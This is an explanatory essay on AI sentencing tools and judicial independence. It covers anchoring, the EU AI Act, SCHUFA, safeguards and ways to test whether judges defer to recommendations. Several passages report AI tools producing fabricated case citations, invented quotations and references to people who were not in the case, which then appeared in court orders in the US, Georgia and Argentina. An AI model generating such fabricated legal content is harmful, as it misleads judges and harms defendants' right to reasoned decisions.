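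The order of paragraphs in a judgment is weak evidence of the order in which the judge thought. He could have consulted the program first and discussed it last. The court's reasoning also does not settle whether a judge gives up her function if she reads a recommended sentence before deciding, which is how most sentencing tools are meant to be used. The answer would depend largely on what she did after reading it.

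Timing also decided a Colombian criminal case. According to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*, the defence in a trial for sexual offences against a child found a draft judgment in the digital file before closing arguments. The draft weighed the evidence, imposed an 18-year sentence and showed signs of AI use. The Supreme Court held that the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial needed protection. A draft conviction written without AI at that stage would have raised much the same doubt about whether the court was still considering the defence's arguments.

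In the United States, two federal judges withdrew AI-assisted orders in civil cases in July 2025. Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research against his instructions, and that his chambers had published an early draft by mistake. Opposing counsel found the errors. Grassley (2025), the senator who questioned both judges, lists quoted statements that the defendants denied making, quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited, and misreported outcomes of earlier cases.

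Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, wrote that a law clerk had used the program Perplexity as a drafting assistant and that the draft order had gone out without the usual review. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted state law and referred to four people who did not appear in the case.

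Wingate had called the mistakes "clerical" and said they came from a failure to check information and did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result. He may well have had good grounds for his decision, but the published reasons failed to justify it, because a reader could not reliably learn those grounds from a text that described the wrong people and misquoted the law.

Both judges tightened their procedures. Wingate now has a second clerk review each draft and attaches printed copies of the cited cases. These checks should catch invented quotations, but they will not catch a real quotation supporting a reason the judge never considered.

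A judge can also adopt AI-generated text without knowing it. In Georgia, a trial judge denied Hannah Payne a new trial after her murder conviction, in an order that quoted heavily from a prosecutor's brief. The prosecutor had used AI, and some of the cases she cited did not exist. SAN's *A prosecutor used AI in a legal brief* reports that the state's Supreme Court told the trial court to reconsider and urged judges to review proposed orders carefully. Even if Payne's lawyers had the better argument on every point, the order would not have shown whether the judge recognized this.

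A judge does not fail to give reasons merely by signing another person's words. Law clerks draft many judgments, and *García Ruiz* allows an appeal court to endorse the reasons of the court below. But the judges of the lower court had reached their own view, and a clerk can explain what a doubtful sentence means and where it came from. A program would answer the same questions by generating more text, so a judge who adopts its draft has more to check than she would with a trusted clerk's.

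A judge who issues a machine-written judgment has given reasons if she has checked the facts and the law, accepts the stated grounds as her own, and would change the sentence if one of them proved unsound. Suppose two judges issue the same machine-written page, which imposes 40 months because the victim was badly hurt. The first has read the medical report and would impose 35 months if the injury were minor. The second has read only the last line of the page. Only the first judge has a reason for the 40 months, and the second could not tell the defendant's lawyer how much the injury had added to the sentence.

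In June 2025, Argentine judge Carlos Richeri sentenced Raúl Payalef to two and a half years in prison in a judgment that still contained a chatbot's remark that a section was ready to copy and paste. According to the AI Incident Database, the criminal chamber in Esquel overturned the ruling and ordered a new trial before another judge. CIJur's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), a listing of the decision, includes due process, human control and transparency among its subjects.

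Judges in the province may use AI under a protocol that sets strict conditions. In a later ruling on a further appeal, Poder Judicial del Chubut's *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, the court recounts that the chamber started from the leftover remark and then tested the judgment against that protocol. The chamber would probably never have asked who wrote the rest of the judgment if Richeri had deleted the remark.

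## Safeguards for the judge's independence and what each can do

Under most rules on AI in courts, including the principles set out by Colombia's Constitutional Court, judges must keep control of the decision. Whether a judge can do so depends on what is pushing her towards the recommendation. A warning about automation bias will not help a judge whose promotion depends on how rarely she departs from recommendations. Secure tenure can protect her from that pressure, but it does not reduce the influence of the recommended number on her judgment.

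| Safeguard | Pressure it targets | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about over-reliance | Automation bias | Warnings did not reduce anchoring in laboratory experiments |
| Provisional sentence written first | Anchoring | An online experiment about meals |
| Range, comparison cases or stated uncertainty | Anchoring on a single figure | An online experiment about incomes |
| No recommendation in unusual cases | Trust in a figure based on thin data | Argument only |
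| Departure data kept out of promotion | Pressure from superiors | A weak contrast between China and Malaysia |
| Equal appeal routes | Fear of reversal | Argument only |
| Audit of departures and agreement | Hidden bias and unthinking agreement | Studies of past decisions |

### What the EU AI Act asks of court software

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including helping a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a set of facts. Makers of such systems will have to show that the systems work accurately and that someone has assessed the risks. A 2026 amendment delayed these duties by sixteen months, and according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, they now apply from 2 December 2027.

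Under Recital 61 in the Act's preamble, AI may support a judge's decisions, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duty by itself.

Having a judge make the final decision doesn't take a tool out of the EU AI Act's high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, bases classification on a tool's intended purpose, even if its maker requires a person to approve the output. The Act exempts tools that only prepare for an assessment, but under the draft this exemption doesn't cover any tool that gives a specific recommendation in a case. A program like Malaysia's, which proposes a sentence from past cases, would almost certainly be high-risk. So would software that predicts reoffending from personal data,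 because the Act never exempts a system on its high-risk list that profiles people.

The European Commission's list of examples, *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, describes a tool that would be exempt. It compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft seems to overlook, without suggesting answers. Such a tool could remind a judge that the robber's mother depends on him without giving the judge a number to anchor on.

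The draft guidelines would exempt deviation alerts, which detect departures from earlier decisions, only if a person has already completed the assessment, the software proposes no new outcome, and any later change follows a proper human review. The European Commission's example of an exempt system checks the quality of past decisions and is not used in live cases or to appraise staff. A Chinese-style alert would breach both limits, because it reaches a senior judge before judgment and can affect the trial judge's grade.

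An alert built for court managers might still fall outside the rules for courts, because the draft excludes judicial administration from the category of judicial authorities. It could then be high-risk only under the Act's separate heading for managing workers, if judges count as workers. This gap is awkward because the managers' version is the more dangerous one for the judge.

Two common sources of recommendations also mostly fall outside the rules for high-risk AI systems. A printed guideline table is not an AI system, and a general chatbot is usually not high-risk because its maker did not intend it for sentencing. A court that adapts a chatbot for sentencing may take on the maker's duties, but nobody has to test an ordinary chatbot for sentencing before a judge types a question into it.

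### Awareness, override and explanation

Under *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, makers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output and disregard or reverse it. Makers must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names.

Making judges aware of automation bias is a weak remedy if the bias behaves like anchoring, since warnings did not reduce anchoring in the experiments that Englich cites. The power to disregard the output adds little in court, where judges normally have it already. It also protects the judge only from the software, and a judge who dismisses a recommendation may still have to explain herself to the court president.

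Article 14 also generally requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote face-recognition system before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for a recommended sentence. A second judge who read the file without seeing the recommendation would be a strong but expensive check.

*Article 86*, also in the European Commission's edition, gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output seriously affects them. The court, as the system's user, must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. National law can restrict the right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, points out that the right matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide one. The GDPR doesn't cover the work of criminal courts, so Article 86 may be more useful to defendants than to most other people.

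A defendant could ask whether the judge saw a recommended sentence, what it was and how it affected the outcome. The judge can answer the first two questions from the record, but her answer to the third could be mistaken even if it is sincere.

In England, by contrast, judges generally need not describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, although the October 2025 version of the judiciary's AI guidance makes them personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. A defendant might therefore never learn that the judge had asked a chatbot about the sentence.

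The 2026 amendment to the AI Act leaves national authorities to supervise AI systems used in courts. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the EU's AI Office sole charge of some systems built on general-purpose models but excludes those for the administration of justice. Article 74 of the Act also forbids supervisors from interfering with judges' judicial work. A national authority could order a vendor to repair a faulty tool, but national criminal procedure determines whether a sentence based on the faulty output should stand.

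### What a SCHUFA test would have to prove about a judge

The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores comes closest to a legal test for advice that binds in practice. A German bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave them a poor score. The agency could say that the decision was the bank's, while the bank could claim not to know how the score was calculated. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in 2023 by treating the score itself as an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases.

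The same evidence would prove much less about a judge. Suppose two judges each write down the sentence they have in mind before opening the recommendation, and each then imposes the recommended sentence in 95 cases out of 100. The first judge's notes match the recommendation in 92 cases and the second's in only 40. Both agree with the software as often as the bank did, but only the second relies heavily on it, since she changed her mind in at least 55 cases.

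A SCHUFA-style test for judges would therefore depend on what the judge would have done without the recommendation. Provisional notes are the best evidence of this. If there are none, a defendant could look at the judge's sentences during an accidental interruption, such as a software fault that hid the recommendations for a month. If her sentences hardly changed, she probably was not relying on the recommendations much.

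Evidence of this kind shows a judge's habits but does not establish that the recommendation influenced the particular sentence under appeal. Even the second judge reached 40 of her sentences unaided. A workable rule might presume influence once the defendant has proved the pattern, and let the judge's dated note for the case rebut that presumption. Without some presumption, the defendant would have to prove what went on in the judge's mind.

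SCHUFA interprets the GDPR, so a criminal court would have to look to Directive 2016/680 instead. Article 11 of the directive bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards that include at least human intervention. A court could read "solely" as broadly as in SCHUFA. In sentencing, the obvious form of human intervention would be a new hearing before a judge who had not seen the recommendation.

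### Policies that keep predictions out of court

Some court systems are considering simpler rules. Brian Leveson, a retired judge, reviewed the criminal courts of England and Wales for the government. According to Legal Cheek, the second part of his *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026) contains 135 recommendations, many of which support using AI for tasks such as transcription, translation and summaries. But Leveson warns against predictive tools because they could be biased, and would use AI "solely to augment rather than replace human decision-making".

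That formula covers a judge who hands over the decision. It is less clear how it would apply to a judge who keeps the decision but nearly always follows the recommendation, because a vendor can describe any recommendation as augmenting her judgment. UNESCO's non-binding 2025 guidelines for courts also rely on the distinction between assisting judges and replacing them.

India's Supreme Court proposed a much firmer rule in draft regulations that it published for consultation in June 2026. *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*, by the blogger rawveg (2026), quotes the draft. It would forbid AI to adjudicate or sentence, and would also forbid risk scoring of any kind, including predictions of reoffending and bail assessments. No authority could relax these bans. Courts could still use AI for scheduling, transcription, translation, document checks and legal research.

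A ban is the only safeguard that reliably stops an official tool from anchoring a judge, because she never sees its figure. But a ban also gives up any benefit the tool would have brought, such as the lower imprisonment that Stevenson and Doleac's main simulation suggested for Virginia. Banned tools are also hard to distinguish from permitted ones. If a permitted research tool returns ten similar robberies with sentences of around 40 months, the judge has effectively seen a recommendation.

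### Changing what the judge sees, and when

A court that keeps its sentencing tool can require the judge to record a provisional sentence before seeing the recommendation. She then considers the facts before the software's figure can affect which of them come to mind.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea outside courts in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment in which 199 people made choices about meals with an AI's help. The researchers tried three ways of making people think first, including having them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Judges who resent an extra step could defeat it by typing any figure to reach the next screen.

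A provisional sentence also lets a court measure the recommendation's influence. The share of the distance that the judge moves is

weight = (final sentence − provisional sentence) / (recommendation − provisional sentence).

Suppose a judge writes down 18 months, then sees a recommendation of 26 and imposes 20. She has moved 2 of the 8 months toward the recommendation, giving it a weight of 25 percent. One such figure means little, since she may have had a good reason to reconsider. But if her average weight over 200 cases is 90 percent, her own view hardly affects her sentences.

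Notes of a judge's initial view, written before the judge sees the recommendation, would create a new way to monitor judges, so it matters who can read them. Researchers need the notes, but not the judges' names. A defendant has a good claim to see the note in his own case, especially if the sentence rose after the judge saw the recommendation. A court president has no good reason to see them. Recording an initial view this way also fits poorly with US federal practice, where judges must start from the guideline range.

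Another design shows the judge the full list of sentences in comparable cases instead of only their average. Suppose ten comparable robbers received 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 24, 28, 30, 36 and 48 months. A judge who sees only the average, about 25 months, may think 18 is unusual. She can see from the full list that three of the ten got 18 or less. If the list comes with case summaries, she can also check whether the man who got 48 months had a gun.

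A range or a list can still anchor, but comparison cases give the judge something to argue with, and a bare number does not.

Risk scores can be shown to judges with their uncertainty stated. In an online experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020), people guessed whether strangers earned more than a certain amount, with help from a model. Displaying the model's confidence helped them judge when to trust it but did not by itself make their decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that, to decide more accurately, people also need knowledge that the model lacks. Judges often have such knowledge, so they might gain more from the display than the participants did, but only a trial in court could show whether they do.

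A tool can also withhold its recommendation when it has too little data, for instance fewer than twenty similar cases. This safeguard covers crimes that are rare in the data, but it does not cover cases that look ordinary on the form and are unusual for a reason nobody recorded, such as a man turning himself in to protect a friend. A judge who knows such a fact would need the power to switch off the recommendation before seeing it.

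Randomly withholding recommendations in a few ordinary cases would be even more useful. If a court with 10,000 cases a year withheld them in 5 percent, judges would pass 500 sentences a year without seeing the software's figure. If those sentences had a standard deviation of 12 months, their average would have a standard error of about half a month, precise enough to detect an overall effect of a month and a half. A smaller trial would need to run longer.

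Those 500 cases would also help with models that learn from sentences they have influenced. If judges think 12 months is right but a recommendation of 24 leads them to impose 18, a model retrained only on cases where the recommendation was withheld would learn 12 in the first year. But judges would remember the software's usual figures, so those sentences would not be entirely free of its influence.

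### Who holds the data, who appeals and who audits

None of these designs protects a judge from her superiors. To do that, a court has to withhold her departure rate from whoever decides on her promotion, bonus or next posting. A research office outside the chain of command could hold the data, replace names with codes, and send each judge her own figures in confidence. Researchers would keep most of what they need, which they do not under France's ban on profiling judges. Some supervisor must still be able to learn a judge's name when there is strong evidence of discrimination. A sensible rule would require a pattern over many cases and a formal complaint that the judge can answer.

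Appeals can also push judges towards a recommendation. *Rita* allows US appeal courts to presume that a sentence within the guideline range is reasonable, which may have this effect. Equal routes of appeal would mean the same grounds of appeal and the same standard of review whether the judge followed the recommendation or departed from it. They work best when judges must explain both kinds of decision equally, since an appeal court can do little with an unexplained sentence. Because US appeal courts may choose whether to adopt the presumption, researchers could compare trial judges in regions where it applies with those in regions where it doesn't, although the regions differ in other ways too.

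If sentences that follow the recommendation were as open to appeal as those that depart from it, more defendants would challenge ordinary sentences, and most would lose. An appeal court could limit this by hearing an appeal against a recommended sentence only if the defendant had made a specific argument at the sentencing hearing and the judge had not answered it.

An audit can reveal patterns that no single appeal can. It has to cover agreement with the recommendation as well as departures from it, because either can be biased. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies with contrasting findings. Albright found that Kentucky's judges overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. At a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the gap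 between Black and white children in the share of reports referred for investigation was 9 percent when staff used their own judgment, compared with 20 percent under the algorithm alone. An auditor therefore has to compare the actual outcomes with those the tool would have produced alone.

Auditors should also check what people typed into the tool. Lee and colleagues cite fieldwork in a police department and a criminal court by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin, who found that algorithms tended to move discretion to less visible places rather than remove it. At sentencing, an official who thinks the recommendation for a fatal accident is too harsh can record the conduct as negligent rather than reckless. Under the federal manslaughter guideline, that choice alone changes the range from 27–33 months to 10–16 months. If the judge then imposes 12 months, the sentence appears in the statistics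 as following the guidelines.

### Green's criticism of human oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They miss bad advice and often override good advice. Yet the policies make a flawed tool look acceptable because a person remains in charge, and they let the agency and the vendor blame that person when something goes wrong.

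The warning that *Loomis* requires leaves each judge to deal with weaknesses in COMPAS that she cannot measure.

Green would put the burden on the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its staff can oversee it properly. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

The evidence is mixed on whether people correct a tool's mistakes. In an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, cited by Lee and colleagues, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate, which supports Green's view. But a study of child welfare screening by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that hotline staff followed the recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. Those staff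 could look up other information about the family, whereas a bail judge with five minutes and one written report has much less to check a score against.

On paper, the AI Act addresses part of the criticism. It requires human oversight in addition to accuracy and risk controls, and under the draft guidelines a maker cannot use a human's approval to avoid those duties. The Act does not require the proof Green wants that judges using the tool in their own courtrooms notice its mistakes.

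Another reply is that a judge does more than supervise software. If a sentence must express the community's condemnation through someone with the standing to do so, the judge has to decide it even if she is bad at checking algorithms. This is a good reason to keep the judge, but it does not answer Green's objection to the tool, because a court can keep the judge and drop the tool.

Green's demand for evidence is hardest to meet when software proposes a sentence. An agency can show that sentences became more alike, or that a racial gap narrowed, but not that sentences became more just. His test might exclude such tools altogether if applied strictly. A legislature that cares mainly about consistency could reasonably accept the narrower evidence, provided it says openly that the tool offers only consistency.

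### Testing whether a judge is still deciding

The departure rate is not reliable evidence of a judge's independence, though courts often cite it to show that oversight works. A low rate does not prove capture, meaning that the judge has stopped deciding for herself. She may follow a good guideline in 95 percent of cases because she has considered it each time and agreed. Nor does a high rate prove independence, since a judge may depart in half of her cases because she dislikes young men with tattoos.

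We learn more by planting errors. Suppose three judges each sentence in 100 mock cases. In ten of them, the recommendation is too high because the form lists someone else's conviction, which a careful reader of the file could notice.

| Judge | Departures | Planted errors among them | Other departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Judges A and B depart at the same rate, but A catches every error while B catches no more than random departures would. Judge C departs five times as often, but she too finds errors no better than chance. Her other 45 departures may still be sound, since she may object to the guideline on principle. The test measures whether a judge checks the recommendation against the file, and a judge who never does this is hardly overseeing the recommendation.

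This test should use mock cases, because no court should plant a false conviction in a real defendant's file. But judges who know they are in a test may read more carefully than usual. Accidental errors in real cases, like those on Maryland's worksheets, avoid this problem, but researchers have to wait for them to occur and then find them.

Lee and colleagues used a method that can test real decisions without planting false scores. They built two models to predict admission to a selective American university, with the same design but slightly different training data. The models were about equally accurate, yet they placed 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the scale. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see, so any difference in admissions had to come from the score shown. No applicant received a score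 from a model known to be worse.

Where the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the effect could easily be zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw largely did not affect their decisions. But the 95 percent confidence interval reaches about 1.1 points, and only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that showing the higher score raised an applicant's chances by a quarter.

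The design would transfer to sentencing, but the result may not, because admissions officers also differ from judges. The university used the score to direct officers' attention rather than to propose an outcome. Officers had essays and letters to read, and no higher court reviewed their decisions.

A court could train two equally accurate models on different years of past sentences and randomly show each judge one model's recommendation. If the two recommendations differ by 4 months on average, and sentences are 1 month longer when the judge sees the higher one, the recommendation has a weight of 25 percent. If sentences typically vary by 6 months among cases with similar recommendations, the court would need about 1,100 cases for an 80 percent chance of detecting that 1-month effect.

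Some defendants would serve longer because of the model they happened to draw. This already happens, unmeasured, wherever a court picks one model from several equally good ones. A court could reduce the harm by telling the defence both figures after sentence and allowing an appeal where they were far apart.

A weight above zero does not prove that a judge has lost her independence, because the sentences of a judge who sensibly learns from an accurate tool will also move with its recommendations. The two tests are most useful together. A judge who gives the recommendation some weight in ordinary cases but abandons it when the case file contradicts the form is using it as evidence. If she follows it just as closely when it rests on a conviction that belongs to someone else, she is deferring to it, however often she departs from recommendations overall.
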